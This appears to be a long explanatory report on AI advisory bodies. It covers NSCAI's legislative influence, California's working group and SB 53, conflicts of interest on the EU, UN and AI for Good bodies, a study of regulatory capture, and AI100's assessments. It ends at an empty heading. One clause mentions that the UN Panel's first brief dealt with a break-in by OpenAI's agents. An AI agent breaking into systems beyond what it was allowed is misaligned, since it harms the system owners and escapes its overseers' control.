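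A count of new laws can mislead, because governments can carry out a recommendation and then let it lapse. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) rated about 35% of Solarium's original 82 recommendations as fully implemented, down from 48% a year earlier. Congress made some effort to follow up on NSCAI's advice. ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* contains a clause that required the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress every year for two years on each of NSCAI's recommendations to the department, with a timetable for those he accepted and a justification for those he did not.

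These counts exclude actions by the executive branch. The commissioners recommended coordinating with allies to control exports of advanced chip-making equipment, and the United States introduced broad controls on sales to China in October 2022. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, had joined the White House staff in 2021, so he may have brought the idea with him. But others in Washington were also asking for such controls, including researchers at the centre Matheny used to run.

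### Advantage first, safety second

Most of the commission's advice was about how the United States could stay ahead. "We want America to win," Schmidt told Langevin's subcommittee in 2020. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025 and non-defence research spending to reach $32 billion a year by 2026.

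The commissioners cared about safety partly because they thought commanders would not adopt, and Congress would not fund, systems that failed unpredictably. So they asked for more testing and more research on reliability. They rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in the American interest, but they wanted the government to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They described this principle as existing American policy. The 2024 agreement on it between the American and Chinese presidents could therefore have had sources other than the scientists' dialogues.

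The Batch reports the main criticism, that promoting military AI in this way could feed an arms race. In its *Recommendations*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a standing body that reports to Congress every year, later went much further and proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, but he said of the details, "We sort of left that to the executive branch." NSCAI would probably have attached draft legal text for the contract authority. Congress created no such programme in its next two defence acts, though the programme's cost and subject were bigger obstacles than the lack of draft text.

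### How EPIC opened the commission's meetings

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees of outside experts that advise the federal government to announce their meetings in advance, hold them in public and let people inspect their papers, with exceptions for matters such as classified information. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for records it already holds.

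NSCAI at first acted as though the open-meeting law did not apply to it. In its first year it held dozens of meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all in private. EPIC, a non-profit that campaigns on privacy, asked for records and access, and sued in September 2019. Judge Trevor McFadden denied EPIC's request for an immediate order but ruled that December that the commission was an agency and had to answer requests for records. The commission then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. The judge rejected that argument in June 2020 because he saw no conflict between releasing existing records on request and opening new meetings, and he ordered the commission to do both.

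By the time of its final report, the commission had held five public sessions, with about 15 hours of discussion streamed online, and had released more than 2,500 pages of records. The commissioners described this as evidence of their commitment to transparency, although they had argued in court that they were not required to do these things.

The June 2020 ruling came too late to affect the most successful advice. Langevin traced his 13 provisions to the March 2020 memo, which the commissioners had prepared in private. Opening the later meetings did not get EPIC the policies it wanted either. The final report recommended risk assessments and an independent auditor for government AI, but no binding limits on how agencies may use it. Public access did make the commission easier to scrutinise. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, for instance,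 records that commissioners Andrew Moore and Eric Horvitz abstained from two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest.

### California's working group and SB 53

California's working group came out of a failed attempt to regulate AI. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on the largest AI models. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

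Newsom announced the same day that three experts would help the state develop workable rules: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The three led a working group that published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. Rishi Bommasani, who proposed a consensus-building role for NeurIPS, was one of its lead writers.

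The group took no position on any bill. Its members argued that companies know far more about their models than governments do, and that policy should start by making this information public. They cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about the harm from its products.

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The table sets the group's main advice beside both bills.

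| Working group, June 2025 | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose more about safety, security, testing and training data | Published safety plan, with sensitive parts removed | Published safety framework, plus a report with each new model; nothing comparable on training data |
| Protect whistleblowers, possibly including contractors | Protected employees and contractors | Protects employees, with the main protections limited to those who work on serious safety risks |
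| Let independent experts test models, with legal protection for good-faith research | Yearly outside audit | No compulsory audit and no legal protection for researchers; developers disclose their use of outside testers |
| Set up a system for reporting harmful incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Combine computing power with other measures when deciding whom to regulate | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |

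SB 53 follows the group's advice most closely on publishing safety practices and reporting incidents, only partly on whistleblowers, and least closely on independent testing, which the group considered important. But Wiener had written a version of nearly every item into SB 1047 before Newsom appointed the group, so the group can't have been the original source of those ideas in his work.

Outside advocates also carried ideas from one bill to the next. Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, describes its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as a central figure behind SB 53. He previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047.

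The order of events in 2025 is more consistent with the group having influenced the law. In February, SB 53 covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, both carried over from SB 1047. Wiener added the safety frameworks and incident reports in July, about three weeks after the group's final report, and said he was acting on its recommendations. But on 1 July the US Senate had also voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, which could have made a bill like his pointless.

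The group probably mattered most as a guide to what Newsom would sign. He had vetoed one bill and then asked for expert advice, so a new bill built on that advice was awkward for him to refuse. Wiener left out the shutdown requirement and the liability for catastrophic harm, neither of which the group had recommended. But the group's advice doesn't explain every change. Wiener's July text followed its advice on independent checks by requiring outside audits from 2030, and legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. By then most leading developers were also publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, which made a law requiring them easier to accept.

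### Bodies that left less behind

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) was set up under the same 2021 defence act that contains NSCAI's provisions. Its members come from universities, companies and civil society, and they advise the President and a White House office on subjects from competitiveness to the workforce. In their first report, in May 2023, they proposed a chief officer for responsible AI. That October President Biden ordered federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the posts have survived the change of government. The order appears to follow NAIAC's advice, though NAIAC may have been repeating an idea already in circulation, since Schmidt and colleagues had asked for senior officials responsible for AI across the government in March 2021.

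The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board began in April 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In November it helped the department produce a voluntary framework on who should do what to keep AI safe in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025, and the department ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including this one. The framework was then two months old, and it was too soon to know whether companies would follow it.

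Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators, one Democrat and two Republicans, held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, with more than 150 guests in total. They closed the meetings to the public, which was legal because the advisory-committee law doesn't apply to Congress. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that left the drafting of bills to the Senate's committees. Its most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research, a figure they took from NSCAI, which had proposed it three years earlier. Congress did not provide the money.

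### Why did some get further than others?

| Body | Who asked for it | Draft legislation | Staff | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | Congress | Yes | Full-time, plus people on loan | Carried on under a new president |
| California working group | Governor | No | Academic and think-tank researchers | No change occurred |
| NAIAC | Congress | No | Support from the Commerce Department | Stayed in statute |
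| Homeland Security board | President | No | Department officials | Dissolved |
| Senate forums | Senate leaders | No | Senators' aides | Schumer's party lost its majority |

Ready-made legislative text clearly helped NSCAI, but the California group succeeded without it. In both cases, a legislator who wanted the advice already had a bill in progress. Langevin and Stefanik could amend the defence bill that Congress passes every year, and it became law in 2021 despite President Trump's veto. Wiener needed a version of his bill that the governor would accept. NAIAC mainly advised the President, who can direct agencies but can't pass a statute.

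The Senate forums are harder to explain, because the organisers were legislators and Schumer controlled the Senate's timetable. The forums also heard from many more people than NSCAI had members. But they covered subjects from copyright to national security and handed the results to several committees with different priorities. NSCAI, by contrast, sent most of its early proposals to the committees that helped to create it.

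The advice itself differed too. Congress mostly took NSCAI's proposals on hiring and organisation, which cost little and had few opponents. The commissioners also proposed a technology council under the Vice President and a new academy to train digital specialists for government, but Congress created neither. The other bodies might have a better record if they had limited their advice to the Pentagon's hiring rules. Five cases that differ in so many ways can't show how much each factor contributed.

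A new administration can quickly end a body created by a president's order. Only Congress can abolish a body created by statute, such as NAIAC, but an administration can still leave its seats empty or ignore its reports. NSCAI's people continued through the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organisation that Schmidt set up to build on the commission's work after October 2021. SCSP can keep lobbying for the commission's recommendations, but it has no mandate from Congress and no duty to open its meetings.

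In late 2026 the federal government has several sources of advice on AI, but none closely resembles the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The National AI Advisory Committee still exists in law. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump re-established in January 2025, covers AI along with other areas of science. Congress also ordered the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 to prepare for much more capable systems, but its members are officials, not outside experts. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is the most similar to NSCAI, since it has its own staff and reports to Congress every year. Its subject is China, however, and AI is one of many topics it covers.

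## Who sits on these bodies, who picks them and who pays?

Company employees held 23 of the 50 seats on the EU expert group, at least four of the 15 on NSCAI and seven of the 40 on the UN Panel. Critics have accused all three bodies of conflicts of interest, meaning that a job, a grant or a shareholding gave some members a stake in the conclusions. Such stakes are easy to find, but there is little evidence that any of them changed a finding, partly because outsiders seldom see members' declarations or the arguments over a draft.

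### Five memberships compared

| Body | Members | Region and gender | Who appoints | Who pays | Conflict-of-interest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | 50 at the end: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, 6 from civil society, 4 from public bodies | Mostly Europe | European Commission | EU budget | Members serving in a personal capacity declared their interests; the Commission kept the declarations private |
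| NSCAI | 15, including serving executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | United States; 4 women, 11 men | Two cabinet secretaries and senior members of six congressional committees | US defence budget | Commissioners could abstain from chapters; no public list of their investments |
| Safety Report advisers, 2026 | 32 nominees, both scientists and officials | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Each country or organisation picks its own | Britain, with Mila sharing the secretariat | Not stated in the list of advisers |
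| UN Panel | 40: 27 mainly at universities, 7 at companies, 6 elsewhere | All five UN regions; 19 women, 21 men | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | UN resources, plus Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Members disclose interests to the UN; at most two share a nationality or employer |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 | Mostly Europe | European Commission | EU budget | Independent of all AI providers; public declarations |

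The figures for the EU expert group come from Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, who gave them in reply to a question from the European Parliament (Breton, 2022, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*). The split for the UN Panel is based on the main post that the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists for each person. This split understates the ties to business, because several of the academics have founded companies, and Jian Wang, who now directs a Chinese research laboratory, founded Alibaba's cloud service.

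Nationality is also a poor guide to where the UN Panel's members work, and fewer work in developing countries than their nationalities suggest. Only two are American, the most the General Assembly allowed, but at least seven have their main job in the United States, including experts from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Of the eight Africans, four hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, and a fifth runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Members who have moved abroad may still know their home countries well.

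Similarly, the UN Panel's limit of two members per employer doesn't stop four companies from each placing one employee on it.

### Commissioners with something to sell

NSCAI urged the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while some commissioners worked for companies that could supply it. Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud division and Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft. In December 2022 the Pentagon divided a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion among those four companies. The award shows how much the commissioners' employers stood to gain from the kind of spending the commission recommended. It isn't evidence of a payoff, because the Pentagon had started planning a large cloud contract before Congress created the commission.

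Eric Schmidt, the chairman, still owned a large stake in Google's parent company. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman, and that he had not disclosed them publicly. A spokesperson told CNBC that Schmidt had followed all the rules. The rules did not require him to make his holdings public.

The conflict of interest looks less serious given the advice Congress adopted, because the provisions on hiring and organisation did little to raise the value of anyone's shares. The research spending the commission wanted could have helped the industry much more, but Congress never provided it.

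### Company money in the EU expert group

Business had 46% of the seats on the EU expert group by either of two counts. In Breton's final figures, 23 of the 50 members came from business. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 26 of 56, probably because it included members who left early. The Commission replaced those members, where it could, with people of similar background from a reserve list, which would explain why the share stayed the same.

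Google and IBM had seats alongside European companies such as Airbus and BMW. Thiébault Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation complained to EUobserver that six people from civil society was very few. His organisation got a place only when a smaller affiliated union withdrew. According to internal documents EUobserver obtained, the Commission originally planned for more civil society experts and fewer company representatives.

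Breton replied that the group had to advise on investment as well as ethics, so it needed companies of different types and sizes. That is a fair reason to invite many companies, but it does not explain why civil society got fewer places than planned, since workers, consumers and patients are varied too.

EUobserver also found that at least nine of the group's academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because a big technical university has hundreds of funders and a professor may never deal with most of them. Two cases were more direct:

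- Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher, ran a laboratory that Google and Microsoft funded. In a paper on AI principles, published while he was on the group, he declared funding from Google and Facebook. He told EUobserver that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders".
- Andrea Renda held a chair at the College of Europe that Google paid for, throughout his time on the group. He said Google had taken no part in choosing him and had never interfered in his work.

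Nobody has produced evidence against either reply. Mohamed Abdalla, a Toronto researcher and critic of industry funding, raised a different objection, which applies even if every funded professor is sincere. He argued that academics who are critical of technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies fund, so friendlier views become over-represented.

Members who served in a personal capacity had to be free of conflicts of interest, and Breton told Parliament that the Commission had scrutinised their declarations. When EUobserver asked to see the declarations, the Commission refused because they contained personal data, so outsiders cannot verify that it checked them properly.

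The clearest allegation of company pressure comes from Thomas Metzinger, who told EUobserver that industry representatives had threatened to leave during the dispute over red lines unless the word "non-negotiable" was removed. He is the only named source for the threat. Companies did not always get their way. Other members rejected a proposal by Google's representative to copy part of the company's ethics guidelines into the group's recommendations, and they refused to draft the documents in Google Docs.

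### A campaign group against a British taskforce

In 2023 the British government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of its AI Safety Institute, to study the most capable models. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) questioned the independence of the people involved, including Paul Christiano, a member of the advisory board. Christiano had won one of the 2015 Puerto Rico grants and later worked at OpenAI, and he had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million. The Citizens wrote that it was unclear whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to its models.

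An open question about whether someone owns shares is a reason to ask for a declaration, but it doesn't show that the person owns any. Advising a charity on a grant to OpenAI would not have given Christiano a stake in the company either. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) warned that members' backgrounds might lead them to neglect public safety. But Byline Times published the same investigation by The Citizens, a campaign group, so the two publications count as one source. Neither identified a decision that private interests had changed.

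The Taskforce had a practical reason to choose such people. In 2023 few experts outside the leading companies had tested those companies' most advanced models, so a government that ruled out everyone who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would have struggled to find staff.

### The UN Panel's employers and donors

Four members of the UN Panel work for large American technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that governments can protect the Panel from large technology companies under those conditions, since some of these firms are accused of suppressing their own employees' research. The UN says that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. The four can't outvote the other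 36 members, but the Panel works by broad consensus, and nobody outside it knows how much weight a single objection carries.

No one on the Panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic. But the UN's previous AI body included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

Governments have objected to the selection as well. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that at the vote in February 2026 the American delegate criticised the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Secretary-General António Guterres said the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital technology office and UNESCO had reviewed the candidates independently. They may have reviewed them well, but all three are UN bodies, and governments had wanted to protect the Panel from the UN's own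 rivalries. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, over a possible conflict of interest. Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, on condition that these are made public. The Panel has named its donors, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that its report gives no amounts or conditions, does not separate cash from help in kind, and includes no declarations of members' interests. They write that none of this is evidence of capture. The article discloses that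 Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

The Omidyar Network, built on the fortune of eBay's founder, also funds Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism. Its donation to the Panel therefore deserves an explanation, but the network is evidently willing to support people who question the Panel's independence.

The most serious accusation came in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems the Panel assesses. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. Byline Times is the only source for both the investigation and the UN's response.

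Some such ties were already public. LawZero, the non-profit of which Bengio is co-president, started in 2025 with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, which had funded OpenAI. A shared donor is a weaker tie than a salary or a shareholding. It also isn't obvious which way any bias would run, because Bengio has used his position to warn about what these companies are building, and the Panel's first brief dealt with a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

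Another complaint is about the members' outlook. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that warnings of existential risk work as free advertising for the industry because they make its products sound extremely powerful. It traces the Panel's language to Bengio's views. Conflict-of-interest forms wouldn't reveal this kind of bias, so a panel can only guard against it by including people who disagree. The UN did choose members with other concerns, such as Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, but readers can't see where they differed from Bengio.

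### Two bodies that people judged by their membership

Google announced an outside council on the ethics of its AI work on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, before it had met. The eight members included Floridi and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James's appointment because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. EUobserver attributes the cancellation to the public outcry. A council with no conservatives would also have drawn complaints, perhaps from legislators. Google had chosen every member and could close the council at any time, so a more popular membership would not have made it independent.

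The AI for Good Global Commission has a more powerful membership. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, convened it in July 2026, with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the chief executive of Salesforce, Marc Benioff, as co-chairs. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) describes it as an attempt to connect the executives who build advanced AI with politicians from around the world. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) names 44 founding members, who divide as follows:

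| Main position | Members |
|---|---|
| Company executive or investor | 27 |
| Head of state or minister | 8 |
| Official of an international organisation | 6 |
| Non-profit or foundation | 2 |
| Industry association | 1 |

None of the commission's 44 members is listed as representing a university, a trade union or a consumer group. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described the commission as full of Big Tech executives and predicted scepticism. Benioff answered that it would bring together those who build AI, deploy it, shape policy and "represent communities". The presidents and ministers can reasonably claim to represent communities, but they hold fewer than a fifth of the seats.

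The membership suits some of the commission's tasks better than others. People who run telephone networks and data centres can do a lot to connect the 2.2 billion people still offline. But the tasks set out in ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* also include considering how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development. The commission's members include the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon and senior executives of Google and Microsoft, companies that hold or sell a large share of that computing power. ITU will provide the secretariat. The overview contains no conflict-of-interest rule or list of funders.

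The commission first met in Geneva in the same week that the UN Panel was due to present its report there. Salesforce, Microsoft and Google have people on both bodies. Governments and journalists could easily confuse an executive forum with a scientific assessment when both carry the UN's name, and this could harm the Panel more than the commission.

### What can news coverage show about capture?

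Critics of these memberships fear regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect it in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues at the 2026 FAccT conference, is the most detailed attempt to document industry influence on AI regulation. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports and earlier work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to hyping technologies and sponsoring events. Two annotators then read each of 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they saw, recording 249 instances. The most common justification in the articles was that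 regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape.

The total combines two very different samples. The researchers took 25 articles from a private forum where they had shared stories about AI regulation and company influence. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around the British, South Korean and French AI summits, selected from a systematic search. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first sample and 3% of the second, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. The apparent frequency of capture therefore depends heavily on how the articles were chosen. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* hides this difference by describing all 100 as coverage of the summits and the EU negotiations.

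Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two annotators chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly agreed on 44 and had no mechanisms in common for 35. They then settled each disagreement together and dropped cases where one of them thought the evidence insufficient. That method is reasonable, but another pair of readers might well have ended with a different number. Some mechanisms are also doubtful examples of capture, since a company that breaches copyright may not have influenced any regulator.

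News reports are good evidence that particular events took place, but poor evidence of how often capture happens, because journalists report what is new and what they can find out. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of people moving between public office and industry, including four in which an official still owned part of a company, and anyone can check or dispute those cases. But a private meeting that nobody leaks produces no article, so the 3% figure for lobbying in Reuters stories doesn't show that lobbying was rare. The average number of capture mechanisms per article rose from about two to about three by the Paris summit, which could reflect bolder companies or more alert reporters.

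The researchers say they did not measure how far capture occurs or whether it changed any law, but they call it an emergency, which goes further than their data. They list their own funders, including the Omidyar Group's AI programme. Their list of mechanisms is probably more useful than their count, because anyone examining an expert body can look for the mechanisms it names, such as company stakes, sponsored research and jobs taken afterwards.

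### Should company experts have seats?

The argument for including industry experts is that companies know things about their systems that they have not published. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says leading developers have begun restricting the release of models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds. Independent scientists can't study a model they can't use, but an expert who helped build one will know which tests are easy to game and which safeguards are too slow or expensive to use in practice.

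That argument fits some appointments better than others. An employee who joins an expert body in a personal capacity presumably still owes the employer confidentiality, and so may be unable to share what they know. Tadesse's work on AI projects in Kenya and Barral's on healthcare are useful to the UN Panel, but for reasons that have little to do with secret models.

The case against giving companies seats is strongest where members decide by consensus, because company representatives can then block wording they dislike, as Metzinger says they did in Brussels. A seat also gives a company prestige, and competitors without one may suspect that the rules will favour companies that have one.

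Excluding the four company employees from the UN Panel would not have changed its reliance on company evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers, or people close to them, for its claims about what AI can do.

An expert body can get much of the information companies hold without giving them a vote. The Safety Report, for example, let companies comment on drafts but not control the wording. The EU scientific panel excludes anyone tied to an AI provider, but can ask the AI Office to demand documents from companies. Both approaches seem better than making insiders members, and the EU's is stronger because companies can't choose what to reveal. The UN Panel has no comparable power, so insiders are more valuable to it, but it could still consult them as witnesses and publish their answers.

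### Disclosure, recusal, quotas and public money

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Tucker and colleagues describe how bodies in other fields handle it. The European Medicines Agency lets anyone search its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee review declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues recommend the most open of these approaches for the UN Panel. Publishing declarations would let outsiders check an accusation like the one in Byline Times. It would not address the problem Abdalla describes, because a group whose members all declare their interests honestly can still lean towards industry.

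Recusal means members stay out of decisions in which they have a stake, as Moore and Horvitz did for two chapters of NSCAI's final report. Recusal works well for a narrow question, such as whether to buy a particular company's product, but badly for whether to regulate AI companies at all, because that affects every employee of every developer. Tucker and colleagues want a standing committee to set and apply the rules, so that members would at least not be the only judges of their own conflicts.

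Quotas deal with the balance of the whole group. A firm limit on industry seats would have forced the Commission to keep closer to its original plan for the EU expert group. But a quota does little under a consensus rule unless members can also vote or publish a dissent. Someone would also have to decide whether people like Savarese, who is both chief scientist of Salesforce and a professor at Stanford, count as industry.

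Public funding for a commission's secretariat doesn't address the problem of members' outside income. Taxpayers funded both NSCAI and the EU expert group, which had that problem and far larger shares of members from companies than the UN Panel does. Public funding matters more for the UN Panel, which depends on a few named donors. Tucker and colleagues propose a pooled fund, so that no donor's money pays for a particular piece of work.

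The easiest first step for the UN Panel would be to publish its members' declarations of interest, since the UN has already collected them from all 40. Privacy could be an obstacle, as the Commission's refusal to release the EU expert group's declarations suggests. The AI Act avoided this problem for the EU's newer scientific panel by requiring publication, so members knew the condition before they applied. The UN could ask its current members for consent and make publication a condition for the next 40.

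## Have the experts' assessments of AI held up?

Whether a panel's members work for AI companies doesn't determine whether the panel is right, so it is also useful to check its past predictions. Expert panels on AI have mostly worried about the right dangers, but they expected too much of self-driving cars and, more seriously, too little of software that reads, writes and reasons.

### A study planned to last a century

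AI100 has the longest record of assessments to check. According to AI100, Eric Horvitz proposed it because the questions before the 2009 AAAI panel were too large for a single study, and Stanford accepted his plan in 2014. GeekWire reports that Horvitz and his wife, Mary, created the endowment. A standing committee of researchers in computer science, sociology, ethics, economics and other fields runs the project and chooses the questions. Every five years the committee recruits a new study panel of people who build AI systems or study their effects, and that panel writes the report.

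AI100 is smaller than the IPCC and has less official standing, although Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who has served on two of its three panels, called it "effectively the IPCC for the AI community" in Axios' *When AI breaks bad* (2021). An AI100 panel has between 12 and 17 members and answers to a university project, while an IPCC report has hundreds of authors and needs governments' approval.

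Every panel is meant to answer the same questions, so that readers can see how the answers change. The 2016 panel had no such list. The committee wrote 12 "standing questions" for the second panel, in 2021, on subjects such as the most important advances, the most pressing dangers and the prospects for more general AI. Readers could therefore compare two full sets of answers for the first time in November 2026.

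### 2016: no imminent threat

The first panel worked in a hurry. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that the committee had expected to spend several years on preparation, but cut the schedule because AI was attracting so much public attention within months of the launch. Barbara Grosz chaired the committee, and Peter Stone chaired the 17-member panel, which drafted its sections in one long day in February 2016. To keep the task manageable, the committee limited it to life in a typical North American city up to 2030, which excluded military AI.

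The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Its members wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to do so soon. They worried more about public misunderstanding, and warned that poorly informed regulation that stifled innovation "would be a tragic mistake". But they also wanted more AI expertise in government, and wanted academics, officials and journalists to be able to examine AI systems for fairness, security and privacy.

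Two prominent safety advocates objected at the time, in an article that the website gotcha! republished. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, agreed with the panel about AI's opportunities but thought it had dismissed the risk of unforeseen technological shifts too hastily. Stuart Russell accepted that no threat was imminent but questioned whether the outlook was too optimistic. Both positions are consistent with the panel's sentence, because a danger 20 years away isn't imminent but may still deserve a research programme.

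Two years later, Grosz and Stone made the bolder claim that general-purpose AI, the kind that could make any device more intelligent, "remains science fiction". They explained that people tend to assume a system able to drive a car should also be able to fold laundry, but the two jobs need very different algorithms.

### 2021: out of the laboratory

The second AI100 panel, which had 17 members and was chaired by Michael Littman of Brown University, found that the field was at a turning point. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) reported that machine learning had moved out of universities and was now translating text, recommending films and helping doctors detect cancers. The committee had prepared more thoroughly than for the first report. It had received more than 100 workshop proposals and funded two, one on predicting people's behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay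 a loan, and one on using AI to care for people. The panel also looked beyond North America.

Its members also annotated the 2016 report. Littman and colleagues see the changed use of words such as "bias", "privacy" and "safety" as a sign that views on social and ethical concerns had shifted in five years. According to GeekWire, the dangers they named included deepfake images and videos, bots that manipulate public opinion, algorithmic bias, and systems that invade privacy by combining data from several sources. That list has held up well. In 2026 the third panel wrote that AI-generated media had ended the assumption that photographs and recordings are inherently trustworthy.

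The 2021 panel thought the field was "still far from producing fully general AI systems". It noted that the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, had become the usual choice for language tasks. But its members expected AI to remain very far from human abilities unless researchers connected it more tightly to the physical world.

### 2026: scaling and its limits

Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-member third panel, which published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026) lists all 12 of its takeaways in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. One, which reads like a reply to Grosz and Stone, is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Another is that military AI, which the first panel had left out, has become "a transformative force in active conflicts".

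The panel's first takeaway is that scaling, which means building AI with ever more data and computing power, produced the main advances of the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints". Developers are therefore turning to models that reason step by step and use more computing power while answering.

Some press headlines were blunter. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to take over from scaling, because new high-quality data is scarce and computing power for the largest models costs too much. The panel was predicting a change of method, although the headline alone might lead a reader to expect progress to stall.

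A month is too short to test that prediction, but early evidence supports it. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the company's 2026 models had needed fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train. Kaplan's account also casts doubt on the other half of the takeaway, because if algorithms were already the main source of progress, the panel may have overstated how much scaling had contributed. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

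The panel was less impressed by AI's economic results. Constantin quotes its verdict that "AI is not yet paying its way", since the benefits do not yet show up in national statistics or company returns. The panel also warned, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." In the last takeaway, the members note that few people predicted where AI would be today, and they expect the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continues. They are probably right, but that does little to help a government plan.

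### Eight statements and what happened

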